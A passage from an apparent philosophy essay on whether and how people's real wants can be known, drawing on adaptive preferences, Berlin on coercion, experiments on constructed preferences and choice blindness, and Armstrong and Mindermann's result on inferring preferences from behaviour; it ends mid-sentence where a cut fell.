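Martha Nussbaum looks instead at how people adapt to bad circumstances. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less than the men earned, with no prospect of promotion, and didn't protest. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and thought of the beatings as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum judges how well these women are doing by a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, safety from violence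 and some control over one's surroundings, rather than by such attitudes. She gives people's informed desires only a supporting role in justifying the list.

Nussbaum can argue that Jayamma's wages were unfair whatever she wanted, so Jayamma's apparent contentment doesn't refute the claim. This is a better argument than saying that Jayamma must really have wanted equal pay all along. Perhaps she did, and kept quiet because complaining was dangerous. But if she had never thought of equal pay as something she might have, her employer could reasonably ask in what sense she wanted it.

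In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader gives a definition that combines the content of a preference with its history. On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were not conducive to her basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and had experience of better conditions.

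A woman may be malnourished because she serves her husband and sons first and thinks it right to eat only what is left. Her preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, and she probably formed it in a household where food was short and women came last. The claim that the third condition holds is partly a prediction, which other people can test by talking to her and helping to make more food available.

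The conversation may also show that they have misunderstood her. She might say that she would love to eat more but her husband would throw her out, in which case she has never stopped wanting food. Khader warns that outsiders often mistake this kind of bargain for distorted values. Teaching such a woman about her own worth would be rather insulting and would leave her just as hungry, because she needs a safer way to get food.

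Khader keeps her conception of flourishing minimal so that people from different cultures can agree on it. She expects aid workers to deliberate with the people they hope to help. If they suspect that a person's preference is adaptive, they have a reason to start that conversation, but the suspicion doesn't show that the person lacks autonomy or that somebody else should choose for her.

This role for persuasion makes Khader's account more credible than a theory that infers people's wants from a list of goods. But skilful persuaders can also change people's minds for the worse. The woman's mother-in-law might persuade her that she should eat even less. Khader therefore still needs the independent judgement about flourishing in her first condition, and moral epistemology could help defend it. A woman might also hear every argument, have plenty to eat for a year, and still prefer to go without.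 It would become increasingly hard to claim that she could still be persuaded, and Khader's definition would then stop applying to her, even if she was still harming herself.

The definition doesn't apply to the news reader unless her habit is much worse than it sounds, because reading angry posts for a few hours each night is compatible with basic flourishing. Even where the definition applies, it describes a want that someone has and might be better off without, which is no reason to think that the person already has a different want.

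### Berlin's objection

Isaiah Berlin thought that claims about what people really want had done enormous political harm. His 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, being one's own master. Berlin describes how the idea of positive liberty can come to justify coercion. People who talk about mastering themselves tend to divide themselves into a higher, rational self and a lower self full of passions. They then identify the higher self with whatever it is rational or good to want. Someone else may claim to know this better than they do, and may also identify the higher self with a church, a class or a state. He can then force people to do what he thinks best and tell them that they are doing what they really want.

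Berlin allows that coercing people for their own good may sometimes be justified, for example for the sake of their health. He objects to the further claim that the person has unknowingly willed it, so it isn't coercion. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation" that equates what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

Suppose the sister deletes the app from the reader's phone. If the sister says, "I know you didn't want this, but those posts were making you cruel," the reader can answer that it was none of her business. But if the sister says, "I only did what you really wanted," the reader has no way to complain. Replying that she *didn't* want it would be pointless, since on the sister's theory the reader's own opinion about what she wants counts for very little.

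Berlin's worry also applies to better-informed selves and higher-order desires, because other people can make false claims about those too. But those theories at least make a person's real wants depend on something about her, so her protests can be evidence against what others say. If the good alone settles what she wants, she could sincerely reject it for her whole life, and her rejection would show only that she was mistaken. The *Gorgias* has a mild example of such arguments. Polus tells Socrates that Socrates really agrees with him and just doesn't want to admit it. A little later Socrates tells Polus that he and everyone else believe that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, which Polus flatly denies. To his credit, Socrates then tries to persuade Polus by questioning him, and accepts that he will have achieved nothing unless Polus himself comes to agree.

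### Knowing what someone wants and having the right to impose it

The best reply to Berlin is that knowing what someone wants doesn't give you authority over her. The philosopher David Estlund similarly argues that being right about what should be done in politics doesn't make experts anyone's boss. The point holds even when nobody disputes what someone wants. A surgeon may know for certain that his patient wants her appendix out, because she has told all her friends so. He still needs her consent to operate, because consent is something she does, and knowing her mind can't replace it.

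If this is right, the tyrant in Berlin's story may be wrong about what people really want, and even if he is right about that, he is wrong to think it permits him to force it on them. A philosopher can therefore hold that what is good settles what people really want and consistently oppose all coercion in their name. The sister could believe her theory and still leave the phone alone. She could instead tell the reader what she thinks the posts are doing to her, which is roughly what Khader would recommend.

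The reply has a limit, because claims about what people want do sometimes carry authority when nobody can ask them. Doctors try to treat an unconscious patient as she would have wanted. A doctor who thought that everyone really wants what is good could ignore everything she had ever said about her treatment, so it matters a great deal to keep what she wanted separate from what was good for her. The distinction between knowledge and authority also doesn't stop people from abusing their supposed knowledge. Berlin was describing what political movements had done, and there were probably philosophers who could have pointed out the fallacy to them.

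The reply also has a drawback. Once the sister accepts that she has no special authority, she gains very little by saying that the reader *wants* to give up the posts rather than that it would be good for her to do so. The second claim is easier to defend, since the sister can support it with evidence about the reader's temper and her evenings. It also lets the reader agree that giving up the posts would be good for her while saying that, for now, she doesn't want to.

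## The view that wants are constructed, and the experiments on self-report and reflection

The reader and her sister disagree about what the reader wants, but both assume she wanted something before the subject came up. Psychologists who study decisions began to doubt this about fifty years ago. They argue that people often form a preference while answering a question or making a choice. If they are right, the question of what the reader *really* wanted beforehand may be about something that didn't exist.

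In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's comparison with three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the last says they aren't anything until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preferences fits the last umpire best. Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a house or a surgical treatment. The idea is much less plausible for simple habits, since few people have to work out each morning whether they take sugar in their coffee.

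### Two bets with the same average

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. One pair looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 of winning 12 chips | 1 in 12 of losing 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 of winning 79 chips | 10 in 12 of losing 5 chips | 9 chips |

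Multiplying each result by its probability gives an average of 11 − 2 = 9 chips for the safer bet and roughly 13.2 − 4.2 = 9 for the long shot, so neither pays better in the long run.

When people chose between a safer bet and a long shot, they picked each about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Of the people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

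*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) proposes, as an explanation for the reversals, that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. The adjustment tends to be rough, so a large prize keeps the price high. When people choose between gambles, they focus more on the probabilities.

Anyone who acts on such preferences can lose money. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a student who three times chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points. He bid 400 points for the safer bet each time, but 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. Somebody could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and have no bet. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with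 his bids and choices.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect as far as economics was concerned. They allowed for thirteen possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. A later experiment traced most of them to the price people set on the long shot. When offered a choice between the bet and a sum below that price, people took the money. Slovic points out that the results don't favour either measure, so they don't show that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it.

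Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and were heavily penalized for inconsistency. Any consistent set of preferences would avoid the penalties, so an economist couldn't conclude from this result that the traders had settled preferences all along and just needed practice to find them. The student could stop losing points either by bidding less for the long shot or by choosing it, so he might learn to be consistent without learning anything about what he had wanted.

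### Reasons that come with the question

Reversals also occur with things people care about more than casino chips. In one experiment, people chose between better air quality and a better computer, and also said how much money each improvement was worth to them. In 41% of cases they chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this, because people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air are nobler.

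A problem about road safety produced an even bigger gap. When people chose between two programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that made the two seem equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the more expensive programme.

Similarly, the reader may have had no view about her ideal feed until the news app asked what she would like to see. The question calls for an answer she can defend, and in-depth reporting is easy to defend. She could have given that answer without lying or hiding a settled taste for angry posts.

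The psychologist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires to discover through introspection. The brain improvises thoughts and reasons from moment to moment, and they are coherent because it uses earlier thoughts and actions as precedents. On this account, the reader opens tonight's angry post partly because she opened last night's, and there is no deeper want behind both.

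Chater's account depends heavily on precedents, though. Suppose a woman has visited her mother every Sunday for twenty years, been glad to go and rearranged holidays around the visits. Other people can discover that she wants to go, even if that want isn't stored anywhere in her head. A stable tendency to choose, feel and plan in a certain way may be all there is to wanting something. Even if Chater is right about how the mind works, some wants would still exist before anyone asked about them.

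The philosopher Ruth Chang gives reasons a larger role. She thinks some options are "on a par", meaning neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. Suppose a woman can't decide between a career in law and a career in philosophy. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But many people in her position would be just as unsure after the raise, so the careers don't seem to be equally good.

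Chang argues that in such cases a person can commit herself to one option, and that the commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. If a woman commits to philosophy, she has a reason to stay up with a difficult paper that she would lack if she were only drifting. She really wants to be a philosopher now, though it would be false to say that she had really wanted it all along. Commitment creates such a reason only when the other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can make a ruinous career worthwhile just by committing to it.

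### Carlsmith on idealised selves

Joe Carlsmith, who has argued that idealised selves may diverge, gives the most detailed philosophical case that people partly create what they value. He used to think it likely that a thing is valuable for someone *because* an idealised version of her would value it. Full-information accounts are versions of this view. He now has three main worries about it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

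He begins by imagining a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a particular slot. Anyone can find out what Clippy values by reading the slot, and we could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check that its goal had stayed the same. People have no such slot. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and idealising is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. On this view, a person's values just are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't pick the right procedure by checking that it leaves her values unchanged. But some procedures must be wrong, since a blow to the head can also change what someone values.

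Full information doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith suspects that anyone who had it would need a brain the size of a galaxy, and he imagines a "galaxy Joe" who started out as him. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is made of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather make a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe gravely tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

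The same difficulty can arise on a smaller scale. Suppose a novel turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers this brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. Someone has to decide whether her idealised self reads it.

We could decide by finding a procedure that is best for everybody, whatever they think of it. But, as Railton allowed, people who learn the same facts in a different order might end up with different values. Reflective equilibrium doesn't avoid this problem, because it doesn't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. In physics we can favour simple theories if they tend to be true, but on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about value, so we can't favour simple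 principles for that reason.

Another way is to choose the procedure for reflection according to each person's present attitudes. This suits the spirit of the view, but people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to want. It also puts their opinions about reflection beyond criticism, though a woman who found that her favourite method would make her give up her closest friendships might sensibly begin to doubt it.

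She can't settle which procedure to use by asking which one she would choose if she were idealised, because the answer depends on how she is idealised. Carlsmith compares this to holding a vote on the best voting system and using the best voting system to count it. People's approval of a procedure after going through it doesn't show that the procedure is good, because brainwashing can also leave people grateful. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. If ten copies of Carlsmith should think for a thousand years before he trusts the answer, he can still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies.

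He takes two replies seriously. The first is that most reasonable procedures may lead to much the same values. The second is that, if they don't, we can live with some vagueness, as we do about exactly who counts as bald. For example, few of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do that, even if they disagreed about everything else.

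Carlsmith's worry about passivity would remain even if the procedures agreed. Suppose someone believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. What she would do is try to do what she should, so asking what she would do only leads her back to asking what she should do. At some point she has to choose without consulting another version of herself. Carlsmith concludes that people must make such choices throughout their reflection as well as at the end of it. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject such a self.

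This seems a strong objection to the view that idealisation *makes* things valuable. It is weaker against someone who consults a better-informed self for evidence, as Lonnie might ask a doctor about milk. Carlsmith also admits that he can't yet explain how creating a value differs from picking one arbitrarily. The reader might decide at midnight that she is the sort of person who reads angry posts, and it would be strange if she couldn't be wrong about that. Carlsmith's friend recoils from Voldemort because of something he already cares about, and other people who create themselves likewise have to start from wants they didn't create.

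### Defending answers they never gave

If people often make up their reasons as they go along, they might also give reasons for choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested this in 2005 and called the result choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes how people looked at pairs of female faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenters then presented the other face as the chosen one and asked for an explanation. People usually didn't notice the switch, and they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. These explanations were about as certain, specific and emotional as explanations of real choices.

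Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the photograph experiment to moral opinions, which matter more than a preference between strangers' faces. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One statement was that governments should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. When people turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a glued slip of paper had come away and exposed reversed versions of two statements, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now seemed to have strongly supported it.

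Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Independent raters who read the transcripts judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. Those who had rated a particular statement more extremely corrected its reversal more often, but reversing an extreme answer also moves it further along the scale, so there was more to notice. Even so, participants left 31% of the reversed answers from the very ends of the scale uncorrected.

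Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no real views on current moral issues. They are right to be careful, because someone can have a view and still trust a form with her own handwriting on it more than her memory.

Accepting false answers as one's own would be more worrying if it changed what people went on to do. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of voters before the 2010 Swedish election, covering twelve issues that divided the left from the right. With 113 of the voters, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet favouring the other side and stuck it over the original. These voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. Their voting intention then moved by an average of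 15.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 1.7 millimetres among 47 people whose answers the experimenter had not altered.

In the paper's headline figure, 48% were willing to consider changing sides, including 12% who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent switched sides, and another 19% went from a definite preference to being undecided. That is still a lot of movement for a short conversation about a doctored form. But about half of those who didn't move said their political identity or past votes mattered more to them than the score, which suggests that they had settled commitments to rely on.

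A larger study in Argentina found no such shift. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment face to face with 56 people in Buenos Aires, a week before a polarised presidential election. People noticed 40% of the altered answers, and nobody who supported one of the candidates changed their vote. The 3,106 people who finished an online version let 55% of the altered answers stand. Voting intentions changed for 5% of those who saw altered answers and 3.9% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they didn't ask to change them.

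*Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly. Together, these studies suggest that people's opinions on separate issues are easier to disturb than their loyalty to a side.

Some people may also notice the switch and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that people's pupils widened in manipulated trials whether or not they reported anything. The paper suggests that they were hesitant to report the switch rather than blind to it, though wider pupils don't prove that they consciously noticed it. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. But *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions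 to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people still claimed choices they hadn't made, even though the researchers had told them to look out for false feedback.

If politeness explains much of choice blindness, people had more definite attitudes than the early experiments implied. But their explanations would then be even worse evidence of what they wanted, since they would have been defending a choice they partly knew wasn't theirs. An interviewer who hears a fluent, sincere-sounding reason still can't tell whether it played any part in the original choice.

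### Paying, reordering and revising

Surveys about money have a related problem, which economists call hypothetical bias. People tend to say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies in 2005 and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, though a few ratios were much larger. This is weaker evidence that wants are constructed than it may seem. A woman might know that she would give £20 to protect a wetland, but say £27 because it sounds generous and she won't have to pay.

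Order effects are harder to explain that way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. In some versions a bystander diverts the trolley, and in others he pushes a man into its path. The philosophers' verdicts depended on which version they saw first, just as other academics' verdicts did.

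In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This didn't reduce the effect of the order in which the cases were presented, and philosophers who said they already held a stable opinion were just as susceptible. The result is awkward for Rawls's method, but a pause during a questionnaire is very different from months of argument with people who disagree, and trolley cases are designed to be difficult.

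In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which of several rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices broke rules they had accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflicts and let participants change their choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, as Savage had done with the Allais gambles.

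This counts against the idea that every choice expresses what someone wants equally well. The participants judged some of their choices to be mistakes by their own standards. It doesn't show that the revised choices were what they had wanted all along, since they could often have followed the rule by changing a different choice. They may also have felt that the experimenters expected them to make their choices consistent.

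Moral judgements can be fairly stable when nobody interferes with them. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney, changing only the order of the questions. On controversial cases, where people disagree with one another, participants departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Steady answers over two weeks don't prove that the judgements existed before the first session, because people may have made up their minds then and stuck to their answers.

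### A dialogue about respect

None of these experiments gave people much help with thinking. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system meant to provide that help. They accept that people often construct their preferences, and they wanted a language model to help users do this before an AI system learns from them.

In their main study, 21 people watched a simple simulated agent gather apples and rubbish on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. Each person judged whether the agent's behaviour was respectful in several examples and explained why. The language model then guessed which features of the behaviour the person was relying on and suggested others to consider. The person replied and could revise their earlier answers. Afterwards, the person labelled 50 new scenarios as respectful or not, and a language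 model given the whole conversation tried to predict some of those labels.

The model that had the reflective dialogue predicted each person's labels with 68% accuracy, after correcting for the uneven numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenarios. A comparable model that had the person's explanations but no reflective dialogue reached 59%. In a smaller study with nine people and dilemmas about self-driving cars, the figures were 65% and 53%, but the statistical evidence was weaker. An ordinary neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79% on the car dilemmas.

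So the dialogue helped the system predict what people would say next. This doesn't show whether it helped them find out what they thought. Blair and colleagues collected the labels only after the dialogue, so they couldn't measure how many judgements had changed. Seven of the 21 people and one of the nine did go back to revise their answers. In interviews, several said their idea of respect had begun with something simple, such as staying in one's own orchard, and had grown more complicated as they saw more examples. Some credited the model's suggestions for this, while others said they had kept their original view.

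The improvement in accuracy has at least two explanations. The dialogue may have drawn out more of what people already thought, or it may have changed what they thought. In the second case, the system was predicting judgements it had helped to form, using a record of how it had done so. Changing people's judgements isn't necessarily bad, since a good teacher does it too. But if the dialogue may have changed them, accurate prediction can't show that the system discovered anything.

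Doctors face the same difficulty when they help patients choose a treatment. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains the options may be helping to construct the patient's preference. In MacLean's view, this makes shared decisions riskier for the doctor, who should be aware of this influence and avoid dominating the patient. Slovic and two colleagues thought that designers of surveys about the value of the environment should work like architects, helping people build values they can defend, instead of like archaeologists.

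This would change the role of moral epistemology. If a week of thought helps to produce the reader's want, her final verdict is poor evidence of what she wanted at the start. But some ways of helping a person make up her mind are better than others, and moral epistemology could help identify them. For example, Rawls's advice to avoid judging when upset or frightened makes sense even if there is no earlier answer to recover.

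### What would count against the view

The experiments don't show that all wants are unstable, because they mostly concern unfamiliar bets, quick ratings and difficult dilemmas, where construction is most likely. We don't need an experiment to know that a parent wants her child to survive an operation. She would give the same answer in the morning or at night, whether she was asked to choose or to set a price, and she would notice at once if somebody handed her a form with the opposite answer ticked.

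To test a less obvious case, researchers could randomly assign people to approach the same question in very different ways. Some would think first about their evenings and others about their duties as citizens. Some would choose between options and others would price them, and different groups would hear the arguments from people who hoped for different answers. If most people gave the answer that their earlier habits, plans and regrets had predicted, however they had approached the question, and gave the same answer months later, it would be hard to argue that the questioning had created the want.

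Agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because every route might push people in the same direction, as penalties pushed the traders towards consistency. Stability wouldn't be enough either. If the readers who began by thinking about their evenings all settled on less news, those who began by thinking about their duties all settled on better news, and both groups kept their answers for years, their wants would be stable, but the difference between the groups would be the best evidence yet that wants are constructed.

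## Whether wants can be inferred from behaviour without a value judgement

Suppose the news reader does have a settled want about her evenings, one that stays the same however she is questioned. An observer might hope to work it out by watching her for long enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods that economists and computer scientists have developed for inferring wants from behaviour. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that achieves a given goal. Economists and computer scientists both assume that people try to get as much as they can of what they want, given their beliefs.

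The methods can work well. In one project that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

No one disputes that the drivers were trying to arrive on time. But people often make choices about news, food and money that are bad by their own standards, and an observer who allows for this has to tell a mistake from an unusual want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that an observer can't do this from behaviour alone.

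### One policy, any reward

Their proof needs three definitions:

- A policy, written π, is what a person would do in every situation she could be in.
- A reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it.
- A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her good sense, and also her biases and lapses.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy from the start, so he can already predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her longer.

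The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* produces π when given *R*. One such planner ignores its input and always produces π, so *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*. The reader's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything at all.

The observer can't use the reader's behaviour to rule out that planner, because it matches everything she does. The proof looks like a trick because nobody thinks her mind works that way, but to reject the planner for that reason, the observer has to bring in a view about how minds work.

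Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme explanations that fit any policy. Suppose that every night the reader could open an angry post or put the phone down, and she always opens the post:

| Explanation | Reward for opening | Reward for stopping | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants what she clicks and pursues it | 1 | 0 | She takes the higher number |
| She wants the opposite and always fails | −1 | 0 | She takes the lower number |
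| She wants nothing and merely acts | 0 | 0 | She opens the post regardless |

Computer scientists already knew about milder kinds of ambiguity. Doubling all the rewards, or adding 5 to each, is harmless because it doesn't change what she should choose. If an observer can assume that she chooses perfectly, they can remove other ambiguities by watching her in new surroundings. But that doesn't help them decide between the three explanations in the table, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does in the new surroundings.

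The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on another person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function he can't rule out under which he does at least half as badly as possible.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The explanation "she wants to stop and always fails" sounds contrived, so this preference might seem to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

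Any planner and reward function that explain the reader's behaviour can be turned into her policy with one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can write any of the three extreme explanations in a few extra lines. For example, if the reader wants whatever she clicks, her reward function is just "1 if the policy would do this, 0 otherwise". So all three are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

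The same method produces a more worrying rival to what a sensible friend would say about the reader, perhaps that she wants to be well informed but gives in to anger when she is tired. The rival reverses the sign of every reward in the friend's account, and its planner reverses the signs back before doing anything else. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour. According to the rival, she wants to be badly informed and is systematically bad at it. Written as a program, the rival is only a few symbols longer than the friend's account.

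A difference of a few symbols in length may not be enough to decide between the programs, because it may depend on how the programmer chose to write them, which has nothing to do with the reader. For example, "choose the highest number" and "choose the lowest number" are equally long instructions, and the programmer could just as well have begun with a list of costs instead of rewards.

The choice of programming language also matters. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a language could be designed so that the sensible explanation is a single character and all others are enormously long. They therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the restriction seems fair, because anyone who chose a language to make the sensible explanation short would already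 need to know which explanation is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also make a weaker claim. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

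A critic can reply that the policy contains all these quirks too. The shortest program for producing the policy might even work by describing what the reader wants and how she goes wrong, which would make the sensible explanation one of the simplest. The paper doesn't rule this out, but the sensible explanation would then only tie with the extreme ones and with its own reversal, and the observer would still need another reason to choose it.

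### Hume's gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of David Hume's argument that what *is* the case never establishes what *ought* to be the case without an extra assumption. In their comparison, the reader's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought".

The comparison works if the reward function is a standard for judging what she does. Saying that she goes wrong when she opens the post at midnight then means that, given what she wants, she ought to have done something else. The comparison works less well if the reward function only describes what she wants, since that looks like a fact about her psychology. Fox tracks in the snow don't prove that a fox was there, because somebody could have made them with a carved stamp. We need extra assumptions to infer the fox, but they aren't about what ought to be. The theorem shows that we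 can't infer wants from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show whether we need to add a value judgement or just more information.

This case still differs from most scientific inference, because the rival accounts of the reader agree about everything she would do in every situation. Two theories in physics usually predict different results for some experiment, even if nobody can afford to run it. An observer who only wanted to predict what the reader would do could use any of the accounts.

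The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we treat people and some machines as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with treating someone as having preferences in order to identify and satisfy them. For that purpose it matters a great deal which account of her preferences is right, because an assistant who thinks the reader wants to stop will do the opposite of one who thinks she wants to carry on.

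It doesn't follow that the assistants disagree about values. A doctor needs to know a patient's blood group to help him, but the blood group is still a plain fact. The practical purpose explains why we need an answer, but not what kind of assumption will provide it.

### Asking her

Asking the reader what she wants does not solve the problem, because speech is behaviour too, and her policy includes what she would say in reply to every question. The woman who wants nothing and merely acts would also say "I'd like more in-depth reporting", because the planner that does not depend on her wants produces her sentences as well as her clicks.

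To treat the answer as evidence, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and that she knows what she wants. Either assumption can be false. She may have named in-depth reporting because it sounded respectable, or she may be sincere but mistaken, like the people in the choice-blindness experiments who explained choices they had never made. The observer could check whether she seems pleased when she gets what she asked for, but then he has to assume that looking pleased is a sign of having wanted it. These assumptions are mostly reasonable, and they are about whether the evidence is reliable, not about morality.

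*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on what can be learned from records alone. Suppose the reader's log would look the same whether or not she wants the app to lock itself at ten, and a program has to decide from the log whether to lock it. Because the log is the same, the program must behave the same way in both cases. If it locks the app with probability 0.7, it is right 70% of the time if she wants the lock and at most 30% of the time if she doesn't. No program can guarantee being right more than half the time in both cases, and a longer log of the same kind doesn't help.

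The paper adds that a reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to exclude one of the possibilities would help. This is right about the lock, where the program lacks information. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is in a harder position, because he already knows what she would say and how every experiment on her behaviour would turn out. He can only make progress with a reason to exclude some possibilities, and trusting her statements is one way to exclude them.

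### Looking inside the head

People can behave alike for different reasons, so behaviour alone doesn't always show what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. She calls in either case, although the two wants are exact opposites in this hand.

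If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate the odds from the cards and call if she was likely to win, while the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call if she was likely to lose. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading the code helps only if the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" represent those things. With a human Alice, we would have to work out what her brain states represent.

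In a forum thread, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a rule for deriving a person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

We would need a rule for inferring wants from behaviour, but it might come from psychology. Suppose scientists found a state in a reader's brain that grew stronger when she expected a post to infuriate her. If they suppressed it, she lost interest, and if they raised it, she planned her evening around her phone. Most people would take this as strong evidence that she wanted the posts. They would be relying on a theory of what wants do, for example that they combine with beliefs to produce plans. The theory could be wrong, but it needn't include any view about what is worth wanting.

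But one brain state could drive her clicks while another produced her regret and her resolutions to read less. A scan could describe both perfectly without showing which of them is what she *really* wants. Or nothing in her brain might correspond to a planner and a reward function. If wants are partly constructed, as many psychologists believe, dividing her into these two parts may be a convenience for the observer, in which case there is no correct division for him to find.

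### What modest assumptions can recover

An observer who assumes something about how people choose can learn a lot. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much ambiguity remains under the standard assumptions. One common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. For a single choice between opening a post and stopping, it implies

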